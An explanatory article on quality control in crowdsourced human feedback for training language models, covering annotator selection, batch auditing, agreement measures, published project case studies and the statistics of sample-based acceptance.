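# Quality control in crowdsourced feedback for language models: choosing annotators, auditing batches and redoing rejected work

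## How people's judgments are collected to train language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of what the model writes. It became widely known after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and it is now one of several stages in turning a raw model, which only continues the text it receives, into an assistant that answers questions. The judgments come from annotators, whom a developer pays to compare, rate, correct or write examples. A project may need many thousands of judgments, more than the developer's own staff can read, so most go into training unchecked. Quality control consists of choosing annotators with some care, reading a sample of their work, discarding part of it and having that part redone.

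### Kinds of feedback

The most common form of judgment is the preference comparison, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two or more responses and picks the better one. Many projects also ask how much better it is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one, though developers usually reduce the answer to "A" or "B" before training on it. The choice is relative, so even when both responses are wrong, the annotator has to say which is less bad.

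To rate a response, an annotator scores it on its own. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback methods by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, notes that people find it hard to reduce a complicated text to one number, and that scores often fail to separate responses of similar quality. In the survey's example, a system translates a Portuguese sentence praising Portuguese food as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". The sample rating of 0.7 does not show that the translation reverses the meaning. Annotators can instead correct the sentence, changing "worst" to "best" and "are" to "is". A correction takes longer to write but is much more useful. Annotators can also describe a fault in words without repairing it.

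In a demonstration, the annotator writes the whole answer. Developers once bought many of these, but Lambert reports that text from stronger models has largely replaced them, except for some of the hardest problems. Whether AI can replace human preference comparisons is less settled. Academic studies find that AI comparisons work about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

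### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard procedure starts with a language model that developers have already trained on demonstrations so that it answers questions. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and annotators compare them. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the annotators' choices by scoring each response. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers may repeat the process with responses from the improved model. Meta, for example, collected the preference data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages.

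The link between scores and choices is a short formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives in its usual form:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, the model predicts that annotators will split evenly. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

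This formula doesn't account for who made a choice or why, so a label from someone who clicked at random counts as much as one from someone who checked every fact. Random errors mostly blur the scores, and more data can partly make up for them. Systematic errors are worse. If annotators habitually pick the longer response, the reward model will give longer responses higher scores, and the language model will become wordy. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, the best known, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they depend on the labels just as much.

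### Who does the work

For two decades, Amazon Mechanical Turk was the obvious place to hire crowd workers. It was an online marketplace where anyone could post small tasks, and it paid people a few cents at a time, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. It closed permanently on September 30, 2026, so much of the published research on crowd workers describes a marketplace that no longer exists. Prolific, which began with academic surveys and experiments, is still open. It offers more than 200,000 participants, over 300 filters for choosing among them, and separate pools of people whose skill in AI tasks or in a field such as healthcare it has verified.

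Larger developers tend to buy from labelling companies, which recruit and manage annotators under contract. In a typical purchase of preference data, according to Lambert, the two sides agree on detailed instructions and the company delivers a batch every week for about six weeks. The buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. A contract of roughly $500,000 counts as small.

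Firms such as Mercor also recruit specialists, placing doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI laboratories. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate for attorneys. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds that these workers include people facing layoffs, underemployed writers and people with new advanced degrees who cannot find other work. Pay varies widely even within a field. In early December 2026, the job board behind AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed advertised hourly rates for law, medicine and finance of $300 on one platform and $24 on another.

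Practitioners who took part in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) said that choosing among experts, crowd workers and AI was by far the biggest decision in managing annotators. This choice comes before the checks described below and limits what they can achieve.

### Items, batches and pay

An item is the smallest unit of work, here one prompt with the responses to compare. On Prolific, a customer uploads a table with one item per row and writes the questions. According to Prolific's *Working with Batches*, the software then combines each row with the questions to make a task and puts the tasks into groups, and each participant completes one group per submission. By default, one annotator judges each item, and customers who want a second judgment must request and pay for it.

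Prolific requires customers to pay at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends £9 or $12, with more for AI work. Customers review each submission and approve or reject it. Under Prolific's *Submissions guide*, a submission is approved automatically after 21 days if the customer does nothing. Participants aren't paid for rejected work, the rejection goes on their record, and those with enough rejections lose their accounts. On Mechanical Turk, the record was an approval rate, the percentage of a worker's past submissions that customers had accepted, and customers could exclude workers whose rate was below a level they chose.

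Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific both discouraged customers from using rejection as a general penalty for poor work. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Approving and rejecting work* advised customers to reject work only when the worker had clearly made no effort, and never because the instructions were unclear or the worker had misread them. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* sets a similar rule for people who fall short of a customer's accuracy threshold, under which the customer may leave their answers out of the data but must still pay for them. Refusing payment and removing labels are therefore separate decisions, and an approval rate reflects only decisions about payment.

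### The control loop

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends collecting data one batch at a time, so that problems are found in time to fix them. The developer selects annotators, collects a batch, has a reviewer read a sample of it, and accepts or rejects the batch based on that sample. After a rejection, the developer may exclude some annotators and have their items redone, and the cycle starts again. Klie and colleagues add that excluded annotators should keep their pay unless there is compelling evidence of serious fraud.

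*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how a team checked annotators' work for a large multi-country preference dataset. During a training phase, 9.4% of the tasks tested whether annotators were reading, and a group of annotators could not move on until it had passed at least 85% of these tests. In the main phase, annotators had to justify 28% of their choices in writing. Auditors graded the justifications, and the team removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones, pasted the same text or seemed to be using AI to write them.

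In a hypothetical example, a developer wants 1,000 preference comparisons and hires 20 annotators, each of whom had to pass a short qualification test before joining. Each annotator labels 50 comparisons, and each comparison gets one label. At three minutes per label and $12 an hour, each label costs 60 cents and the batch costs $600.

Suppose also that 18 of the annotators choose against the written instructions in 5% of their comparisons, while the other two are hurrying and do so in 40%. No real developer could know these error rates. The 18 produce 45 wrong labels in total and the two produce 40, so the batch contains 85, an error rate of 8.5%.

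A reviewer now reads an audit sample of 100 comparisons, five from each annotator, and finds nine wrong labels: two from each of the two hurried annotators and one from each of five others. The developer had decided in advance to accept at most five errors in the sample, so the batch fails. (How well the sample's error rate represents the other 900 items is a statistical question.) But two errors in five items is weak evidence that an annotator is unreliable when five colleagues have made one each. The reviewer therefore reads 20 more comparisons from each of the two hurried annotators and finds eight wrong labels in each set.

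The developer therefore pays both annotators, excludes them and sends their 100 comparisons to replacements, at a cost of $60. If the replacements are as good as the other 18 annotators, they will get about five wrong, and the batch will contain about 50 wrong labels instead of 85 (ignoring the few that the reviewer corrects). The reviewer has spent about seven hours on 140 comparisons. The repaired batch could still fail, since a second sample of 100 would contain five errors on average and the limit is five.

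### Four causes of a bad label

The example assumed that the two annotators were hurrying, but a reviewer normally sees only a label that looks wrong. Suppose the prompt asks how much paracetamol an adult may take in a day. Response A gives the correct limit in one dry sentence. Response B is warm and thorough, but the limit it gives is too high. The instructions put accuracy first, yet the annotator has chosen B.

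An annotator may give a faulty judgment out of carelessness, without reading the responses. Signs of this include failed attention tests and a completion time far below everyone else's, both of which Prolific accepts as grounds for rejection. Having the item redone by someone who reads the responses will probably fix the problem.

An annotator may also read both responses closely but misunderstand the instructions, taking them to mean that friendliness matters most. Replacing that person may not help, because the replacement will work from the same instructions. The developer has to rewrite the instructions and perhaps recheck labels from annotators who are not yet under suspicion.

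An annotator may also understand the instructions but not know the safe limit for paracetamol. Taking more care does not help much with this lack of skill, but training might. The developer can also send such items to a more experienced annotator, as Klie and colleagues suggest for items that are too hard for the first one.

Careful annotators can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose both responses state the correct limit, but A does so in one sentence and B adds some reassurance. One annotator prefers A and another prefers B, and the instructions give no rule for choosing between them. To a reviewer who prefers A, the label B looks like an error, but redoing it only replaces one person's taste with another's. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preference data often has no true label. Excluding annotators because of such disagreements removes their views from the dataset without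 making the labels more accurate.

All four annotators record the same answer, B. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) uses mouse movements to track how people read, and suggests flagging abnormally fast reading as possible poor work and repeated re-reading as a sign of low confidence. These signals should be good at catching carelessness, but they seem much less likely to distinguish a person who misunderstood the instructions from one who disagrees with the reviewer, since both have read attentively. Telling those two apart requires asking annotators for their reasons, for example through written justifications.

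### Measuring agreement

When two or more people label the same items, a developer can measure how often they agree without knowing the right answers. The developer cannot do this for the invented batch, because each comparison has only one label. Klie and colleagues consider a second label on every item ideal, but it would double the $600 bill.

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. Its weakness is that people agree by luck. Two annotators who choose between A and B by tossing coins will agree on half the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

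κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement rate expected if each annotator assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall proportions. Suppose two people agree on 80 of 100 comparisons and each chooses response A half the time. Chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.6. If they instead mark 100 responses as acceptable or unacceptable, again agree on 80, and each mark 90 as acceptable, chance agreement is 82%. That is slightly higher than their actual agreement, so kappa is about −0.11.

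Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa needs two annotators who have both labelled every item, but alpha also handles larger groups, missing labels and graded scales. This makes alpha suitable for projects where each person labels only a fraction of the data.

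Krippendorff regarded alpha values of 0.8 and above as reliable and those between 0.667 and 0.8 as fit only for tentative conclusions, but Klie and colleagues stress that all such cut-offs are arbitrary. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which built a preference dataset with a small group of PhD students, reports an alpha of 0.701 and calls the agreement substantial, although by Krippendorff's standard it supports only tentative conclusions. The project also discarded 15% of its samples because the annotators could not reach a consensus. Such filtering makes the remaining labels more uniform but may remove the items on which reasonable people differ.

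High agreement shows that a process gives repeatable results, but those results may still be wrong. If all 20 annotators read the instructions as favouring warmth, they would choose the dangerous paracetamol answer nearly every time, and kappa and alpha would both be high. To catch the mistake, the developer would need a gold question (an item whose answer it already knows) or a reviewer who reads the responses and knows the correct dose.

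## What feedback projects report about choosing, checking and redoing

Many project teams describe in an appendix, usually briefly, how they hired annotators and what they did with poor work. One of the most complete accounts comes from a small academic project that chose its annotators, audited their batches and had rejected work redone, and that reported figures for most of these steps.

### A complete loop in one project

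Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, studied how much language models change the tone of a text when they rewrite it. They took 2,697 short texts, including headlines, charity appeals and lines from US presidential debates, and had a language model make each one sound more or less persuasive. Three crowd workers then compared each original with its rewrite. They chose the one with more persuasive language and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy, which gave them six possible answers and no option for a tie.

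The researchers recruited only native English speakers in the UK or the US through Prolific. They also required a bachelor's degree in the arts or humanities, reasoning that such graduates have practice analysing texts. Candidates needed more than 300 past submissions and an approval rate above 95%. The researchers did not test whether people with these records did better work than others.

Each batch contained 90 pairs. Annotators started with four rehearsal pairs and saw feedback on their answers, partly so that they could decide whether the task suited them. The batch also contained seven check questions. Two were attention checks, where the annotator had to select a specified answer. The other five were gold questions, whose answers were treated as known because people in a pilot study had largely agreed on them.

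The researchers accepted an annotator's answers to a batch only if the annotator made at most one mistake on the seven check questions and had a Cohen's kappa above 0.20 with the other people who had judged the same batch. Otherwise, they discarded the whole set, barred the annotator from new batches and gave the work to someone on a list of high performers. They still paid everyone who finished a batch except one person, who went unpaid under Prolific's rules.

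The team had 15.9% of the annotations redone. The final dataset needed about 90 accepted sets of answers (30 batches, three people each), so roughly 14 to 17 sets were rejected, depending on whether the percentage counts rejected sets in the total. A batch took 36.6 minutes on average and pay averaged £20.10 an hour, so one set cost about £12. Redoing them cost roughly £170 to £210 before platform fees, which is very little for a dataset of this size.

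The benefit of this spending is harder to determine. The check questions are good at catching people who don't read. Someone answering at random would pass only about 1.4% of the time, if a gold question counts as correct whenever the annotator picks the right text. But the questions also catch some careful people. An annotator who gets each one right 90% of the time will make two or more mistakes in 15% of batches. A redo rate of 15.9% could therefore reflect a fair amount of carelessness or almost none.

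The agreement condition was much looser. If annotators choose the original and the rewrite about equally often, a kappa of 0.20 on that choice means agreeing on 60% of pairs, against 50% by chance. Pauli and colleagues don't specify whether they calculated kappa on this choice or on all six answers. A low threshold makes sense for a question about tone, where people can reasonably differ, but this one excluded only people whose agreement with any other annotator was close to chance.

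The published dataset has a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, a little under the 0.667 that Krippendorff set as the minimum for tentative conclusions. This alpha was calculated on annotations that had already passed an agreement test. It would almost certainly be lower with the rejected sets included, but Pauli and colleagues don't report that figure, so readers can't tell how much the filter raised agreement.

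The list of high performers probably shaped the dataset more than any of the checks. People on it redid the rejected work and, once the list was long enough, received all the remaining batches. Only 18 people contributed to the dataset, and one of them completed 24 batches. Assuming nobody judged the same batch twice, this person compared about four fifths of all the pairs and supplied more than a quarter of the annotations. The researchers had wanted different annotators partly to get more variety of opinion.

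The paper gives no criteria for joining the list. Annotators received a £3 bonus for high quality based on their answers to the gold questions. Selection for the list may have worked the same way, which would have favoured people who saw persuasion as the pilot group had. Women completed two thirds of the batches, and people who described themselves as white completed 97.8%. The researchers acknowledge that their annotators came from a narrow range of backgrounds. They expect cultural differences in judging persuasive language to be small but left that question for later work.

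### Who redoes rejected work

Pauli and colleagues rejected work by fixed thresholds, whereas Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, used statistics only to decide which annotators' work to read. The Google DeepMind team asked 64 annotators to judge comments that language models had written about short stories. The annotators judged, for example, whether following a comment would improve the story and whether the comment identified the story's biggest problem. Three people judged each of the 1,920 comments.

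Before starting, annotators worked through a tutorial and had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already annotated. After every batch, the team calculated how often each annotator agreed with the others, the median time they spent per story and how much that time varied. The variation is useful because someone who clicks through at a steady pace may have an ordinary median time but unusually little variation. The team then graded the work of annotators with unusual figures by hand. When someone failed, it removed their annotations and gave the items to other people.

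About 360 responses, or 6% of the total, were replaced. The average annotator judged 90 comments, so 360 responses is about four people's work. At the median of 82 seconds per item, replacing these responses took around eight hours.

Grading by hand seems particularly important for this task because agreement varied so much between questions. Alpha was 0.95 on whether a comment offered praise or suggested changes, but only 0.15 on whether annotators agreed with a model's comment that a story was perfect. Rashkin and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the question itself, since people differ on when a story is good enough. An annotator with strict taste could therefore look like an outlier without making any mistakes. An automatic cut-off can't distinguish strict taste from careless work, but a reviewer who reads the answers might.

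Both teams gave rejected items to new people, but researchers who collected written summaries of long videos in 2023 let the original annotators try again. They first paid 171 people to complete a trial task, and 91 annotators worked on the dataset. The researchers then read a random half of each person's summaries. If the work fell short, they explained what was wrong and asked the annotator to redo it. They used the new version if it was better. Otherwise, they discarded both versions and gave the video to someone else.

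A second attempt suits people who misunderstood the instructions, because they learn what the reviewer wanted and can apply it to later items. It is less likely to help someone who was hurrying. Reading half of all the work also takes a lot of time. In the invented batch of 1,000 comparisons, a reviewer spending three minutes on each would need 25 hours to read half, compared with five hours for the audit sample of 100. This may still be worthwhile for summaries of hour-long videos, which are few and take a lot of work to write.

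Under the researchers' written rule, reviewers send work back when less than half of the sampled summaries are poor, but there is no instruction for annotators with half or more. This may be a slip in the wording. The researchers also don't report how many summaries annotators redid or how many second attempts succeeded. The second figure would help other teams choose between retraining people and replacing them.

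### Tests before the work starts

Turning someone away costs less than redoing their work, and most of these teams had an entry test. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a study of when AI judges can stand in for human ones, recruited Prolific workers with a bachelor's degree, fluent English and an approval rate of at least 99%. Candidates took a qualification test of ten examples, and 21 who scored above 80% joined the project. They compared pairs of chatbot responses to 600 prompts, with three to five people judging each pair.

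If all ten examples counted equally, a score above 80% meant at least nine right answers. A test this short often gives the wrong result. Someone who would follow the guidelines correctly on 90% of all possible examples has a 26% chance of failing, and someone who would do so on only 70% has a 15% chance of passing. Better annotators are more likely to pass, but the project still needs to check the work of those who do. *Trust or Escalate* also let annotators skip an item, with a reason, when they had no idea how to judge it, which is a simple way to avoid guesses.

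Longer tests are more reliable. *D2VBench* (2026), a dataset of everyday dilemmas between competing values, required annotators to have a master's degree and score at least 85 out of 100 on a closed-book theory test. Candidates then annotated 50 trial items and needed a kappa of about 0.75 with expert answers. With two equally common labels, that would mean agreeing with the experts on about 88% of items. During training, people could repeat the practice until their answers were consistent enough.

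*D2VBench* also reports looking for annotators with no obvious value biases. Whether such selection is reasonable depends on what the annotator has to decide. If an item asks which values a situation involves, a test against expert answers catches people who have misread it. If it asks which value should win, the same test excludes people who disagree with the experts, so the dataset will show more consensus than exists.

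*Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluated language models in Russian, set the pass mark for its annotator exam at a 0.7 match with reference answers. When a candidate's score differed from the reference, a supervisor read the candidate's comments to judge how large the disagreement was. Candidates could therefore explain if they had understood the criteria but weighed them differently.

*PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, describes a similar calibration phase, after which only people who agreed closely enough with expert labels could start live annotation. Prompts on controversial, toxic or adversarial subjects went only to annotators affiliated with NASK, a Polish research institute, who had extra training in ethics and safety. This is a sensible way to protect people who haven't prepared for such material, but it also means that judgments on the most disputed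 subjects came from a single institution.

Pass marks from different kinds of work aren't comparable. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) required a score of 85% from people who would mark names, addresses, card numbers and other personal data in texts. Quality reviewers then monitored the work continuously and added labels that annotators had missed. Most of these items have a right answer, since a string of digits either is a card number or isn't. Agreement of 85% is much harder to reach on preference comparisons, which often have no right answer.

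A 2023 project gives some idea of how much agreement is realistic when annotators compare summaries. The researchers were using written feedback to train a language model to summarize Reddit posts, and they hired annotators through Surge AI, a labelling company. They chose 31 people after reading samples of candidates' writing and measuring how often candidates agreed with them on comparisons. To measure agreement, they picked the better of two summaries for each of ten posts and had 17 annotators judge the same pairs. The annotators agreed with the researchers 81% of the time and with one another 70% of the time.

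The annotators agreed more with the researchers than with one another, as simple arithmetic predicts. If each annotator independently departs from the researchers' choice 19% of the time, two annotators will agree whenever both follow it or both depart from it, which is 0.81² + 0.19², or about 69% of the time. If the annotators had shared a taste of their own, they would have agreed with one another more often than that. Ten posts are too few to be sure, but the disagreements with the researchers look more like scattered slips and individual differences than a shared preference. A pass mark of 85% or 90% on comparisons would probably exclude many people whom the researchers considered good.

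### What a large developer disclosed

Meta published more about its annotators in 2023 than in its later Llama reports. *Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests for candidate annotators. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and candidates had to score 90% on its opening part to continue. In the second, they answered questions about sensitive topics, ranked answers and wrote some of their own. To pass, they had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the questions. In the remaining tests, they graded prompt-answer pairs and wrote responses to further prompts.

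These tests may not have applied to most of the data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training data, notes that the tests relate to people who wrote demonstrations, and that Meta doesn't say whether people who made preference comparisons had to take them. Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations and more than 1.4 million comparisons. The survey also found no information on how many annotators there were or who they were, and nothing on the subject in Meta's later publications. For Llama 4, released in 2025, it found only a vague statement that classifiers based on language models help select high-quality prompts and responses.

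Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches and set aside 1,000 from each to test its reward models. This also gives a rough check on the labels, because a model can't learn to predict random choices. The reward model for helpfulness predicted the annotators' choice 81% of the time when they had marked one response as significantly better, but only 55% of the time, close to chance, when they had marked it as negligibly better or were unsure. Annotators also agreed with one another less on close pairs.

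In any check based on agreement, annotators who happen to receive many close pairs will look less reliable than colleagues with easy ones, so a fair comparison would have to account for the difficulty of their items. The 1,000 comparisons in the reward-model test come from the same annotators as the rest of the batch, so a reward model that has learned a habit they all share, such as favouring long responses, will score well for predicting it.

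Meta also excluded from its safety data every comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, on the grounds that people would also prefer the safer response. Some of these choices must have been mistakes, but others may have come from annotators who thought Meta's definition of "unsafe" too broad or found the safe response useless. Removing them makes the training signal consistent with Meta's policy, which may well be what a developer wants from safety data. But no one can then tell from the dataset how often annotators disagreed with that policy. *Llama 2* doesn't report how many comparisons the rule removed.

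Large datasets can also depend on a few people. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 115 annotators contributed to the preference dataset that Anthropic published in 2022, but 28 of them produced most of its roughly 170,000 comparisons. Those 28 must have judged thousands each on average. The persuasion project relied similarly on 18 annotators, at least partly because of its quality control.

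### Checking people who give their own opinion

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a project that could not use agreement between annotators to test their work. The researchers, most of them at Meta, wanted to record how preferences differ between people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They told annotators to rely only on their own opinions and to ignore what the company or anyone else might value, so an annotator who disagreed with all the others could still be following the instructions.

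The team therefore checked attention and effort instead. In an attention test, only one of the four responses had anything to do with the prompt. For a prompt requesting a school science essay, for example, one response was an essay and the others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Annotators should choose the essay whatever their values, so the test can identify inattentive annotators without penalizing unusual views.

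The team removed anyone who failed two or more of these attention tests during training. This rule probably removed few people, because each annotator completed only ten training tasks, of which about one on average was an attention test. The pass rate that the team required of each group may have had more effect, because it could hold back as many as 500 people at a time.

The team also checked the written explanations people gave for their choices. During training, auditors graded the explanations in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations, and a group could continue only if at least 85% of its explanations were of medium or high quality. In the main phase, two poor explanations were enough to get someone removed. The team removed more than 350 people over the whole project. A total of 3,603 people took part in collecting the preferences, but it is unclear whether this number includes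 those who were removed. The paper also does not explain what happened to the choices the removed people had already made.

Annotators in Brazil, France and Italy read prompts and responses in their own languages but had to justify their choices in written English, so that the labelling company's managers could audit every country in the same way. The instructions were also in English. The researchers warn that the preferences may therefore not represent places or populations where people don't speak English at all.

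They also think the language requirement made it harder to recruit people with less education outside English-speaking countries. Half of the annotators in France and 45% of those in Italy had at least some graduate education. This is the clearest case these projects report of a quality check narrowing a dataset's coverage. The people it excluded never made a comparison, so they aren't counted among the 350 removals or in any error rate.

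The team also faced obstacles unrelated to quality control. People over 55 struggled with the annotation software and sometimes needed help by video call, and many of their annotations were late or incomplete. The team ran a second wave of recruitment for groups missing from the first, then selected 2,215 annotators whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly matched the targets for their countries. It had planned to match education as well, but found this too difficult.

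### The missing comparison

None of these teams reports how its dataset would have turned out without the controls. To find out, a team would have to keep the rejected annotations, train one model with them and another on the repaired data, and have independent people judge the results. The persuasion project came fairly close to having what this comparison requires. Pauli and colleagues trained a model to predict the annotators' average scores, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with those scores. But they trained and tested it only on accepted work. Retraining it with the rejected sets included would have cost very little, since the researchers had already paid for nearly all of them.

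Redo rates don't show which project had better annotators, because the same group could produce different rates under different rejection rules. The persuasion project had 15.9% of its annotations redone and discarded all 90 of a person's answers if they made two mistakes on check questions. The story project had about 6% redone, and Rashkin and colleagues read a person's work before removing it.

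*Llama 2* has the closest thing to a comparison. Meta set aside millions of demonstrations from outside datasets, trained on a much smaller number it had commissioned, and saw notably better results. It also found that data from different labelling companies and platforms led to models of markedly different quality. Both findings suggest that the source of the data matters a great deal. But the commissioned demonstrations differed from the outside ones in their instructions, subjects and writers, as well as in how carefully Meta checked them, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from checking.

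Meta also compared 180 demonstrations by hand with answers from its own model, and was surprised to find that the model's answers were often as good as the human ones. It concluded that it should spend more of its annotation budget on comparisons and less on demonstrations. The sample was less than 1% of the demonstrations, yet it changed what the company bought. Reading a sample can therefore help in ways other than removing bad labels, and a redo rate would not measure this benefit.

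The table below lists the five procedures that the teams describe in most detail. The last column gives information another team would need to copy the procedure or judge its results.

| Project | Entry requirement | Work checked | Grounds for exclusion | Redo | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauli and colleagues (persuasive texts) | Arts or humanities degree; over 300 Prolific submissions; approval rate above 95% | Seven check questions in each batch of 90, plus agreement with others | Two or more mistakes, or kappa of 0.20 or less | High performers redid 15.9% of annotations | Criteria for high performers; number of people excluded |
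| Rashkin and colleagues (comments on stories) | Tutorial and quiz on three stories | Statistics on everyone after each batch; hand grading of outliers | Failing the regular quality checks | Other annotators redid about 360 responses, or 6% | Pass mark for the quiz; cut-offs for outliers; number of people excluded |
| Video summaries, 2023 | Paid trial task for 171 people | Random half of each annotator's summaries | No general rule given | Same annotator first, then someone else | Number of summaries redone; success rate of second attempts |
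| *Llama 2* | Four tests, for writers of demonstrations | 180 demonstrations in one check; 1,000 comparisons per batch to test reward models | Failing an entry test | No rule given for comparisons | Number of annotators; whether those making comparisons took the tests |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | Ten training tasks; some English | Attention tests in training; written reasons for 28% of choices in the main phase | Two failed attention tests, two poor explanations, copied text or suspected AI use | No rule given | Size of the audit in the main phase; what happened to removed people's choices |

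## The statistics of checking a batch by sample

In the invented batch of 1,000 comparisons, a reviewer read 100, found nine wrong labels and rejected the batch. The whole batch contained 85 wrong labels, so nine was close to the average for a sample of 100. A different 100 could have contained only five errors, and the batch would have passed. If the reviewer picks items at random, we can calculate how often this happens by counting the possible samples.

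### The chance of finding a given number of errors

Suppose a batch of ten labels includes two wrong ones, and a reviewer reads three chosen at random. Of the 120 ways to choose three labels out of ten, 56 contain no wrong labels, 56 contain one, and eight contain both. The reviewer therefore has a 47% chance of seeing no errors, even though a fifth of the batch is wrong.

The same counting works for any batch. If K of the N labels are wrong and the reviewer reads n of them, the chance of finding exactly k errors is

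P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. If 50 labels out of 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer who reads 100 will find exactly five errors only 19% of the time, and between two and eight about 92% of the time.

The developer's rule was to accept a batch if the sample had at most five errors. With a random sample, the original batch, which had 85 wrong labels, would pass about 12% of the time, and the repaired batch, which had about 50, would fail about 38% of the time.

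Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend this formula over the more familiar binomial one, which assumes the same item can be drawn twice. The two give similar answers when the sample is less than a tenth of the batch. Annotation batches are often too small to keep the sample below a tenth, and the binomial formula then tends to require checking more items than necessary.

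### From a count to an error rate

In practice, the reviewer knows k and wants to estimate K. An exact confidence interval excludes values of K that make the observed count too unlikely. If the batch had only 43 wrong labels, the chance of finding nine or more in a sample of 100 would be below 2.5%. If it had 161, the chance of finding nine or fewer would also be below 2.5%. That leaves values from 44 to 160, so the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 4.4% to 16%.

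The 95% describes the method: if a developer calculated such intervals for many batches, at least 95% of them would contain the true rate for their batch. The figure accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, and assumes that the reviewer judged every label correctly.

Klie and colleagues calculated the margin of error for samples of different sizes from a batch of 1,000. At a true error rate of 5%, the margin is plus or minus 4 percentage points for a sample of 100 and 2.75 points for a sample of 200. At a true rate of 10%, the margins are 5.5 and 3.75 points. Doubling the sample from 100 to 200 thus reduces the margin by only about a third. They consider the margin relatively large for samples of up to around 300, and reading 300 comparisons at three minutes each takes 15 hours.

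A plus-or-minus margin also understates how high the true error rate could be, because at low error rates the interval extends further above the estimate than below it. Five errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.8% to 10.9%, and the upper end is more than double the estimate.

The precision of an estimated error rate depends much more on the size of the sample than on the size of the batch. Nine errors in a sample of 100 give a confidence interval of 4.4% to 16% for a batch of 1,000 and 4.2% to 16.4% for a batch of a million. A rule such as "read 10% of every batch" therefore gives much less precise estimates for small batches than for large ones.

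### When the reviewer finds no errors

The simplest textbook confidence interval has a margin of zero when the sample contains no errors, even though the unchecked labels may contain some. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen labels are all correct is about (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so a clean sample of 100 rules out error rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. If that sample came from a batch of 1,000, the exact upper limit is 28 wrong labels in the batch.

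Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has suffered a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and says readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Similarly, when a reviewer reports no errors in a sample, readers should ask how carefully the reviewer checked it, since a quick skim can miss errors.

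A small sample shows very little about an individual annotator. In the invented audit, the reviewer read five comparisons from each person and found no errors for 13 of the 20 annotators. If an annotator labelled 50 items, five correct ones are compatible with up to 21 wrong labels, or 42%. Finding no errors in five items is a reason not to investigate someone further yet, but it doesn't show that the person is good.

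### Accepting or rejecting without an estimate

A developer who only has to decide whether to accept a batch may not need a precise error rate. In acceptance sampling, which the US military first used to check deliveries of equipment, the developer chooses a sample size n and a limit c, and rejects the batch if the sample contains more than c errors.

To find suitable values, the developer first sets an acceptable error rate and a higher, unacceptable one. It then sets the producer's risk, which is the chance of rejecting a batch at the acceptable rate, and the consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a batch at the unacceptable rate. The international standard *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2006) gives the usual values as 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's. Error rates between the acceptable and unacceptable ones form an indifference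 zone, where the developer can tolerate either decision.

The table shows how often two plans accept batches of different quality. The first plan is an example from *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, by the US standards institute NIST, and assumes a very large batch. The second is the rule from the invented batch of 1,000.

| True error rate | Read 52, accept up to 3 errors | Read 100, accept up to 5 errors |
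|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 98% | 99% |
| 3% | 93% | 93% |
| 5% | 74% | 62% |
| 8% | 39% | 17% |
| 10% | 22% | 5% |

Both plans accept 93% of batches with 3% errors, but the larger sample is much better at rejecting batches with 8% or 10% errors. Neither plan distinguishes well between batches with 3% and 5% errors.

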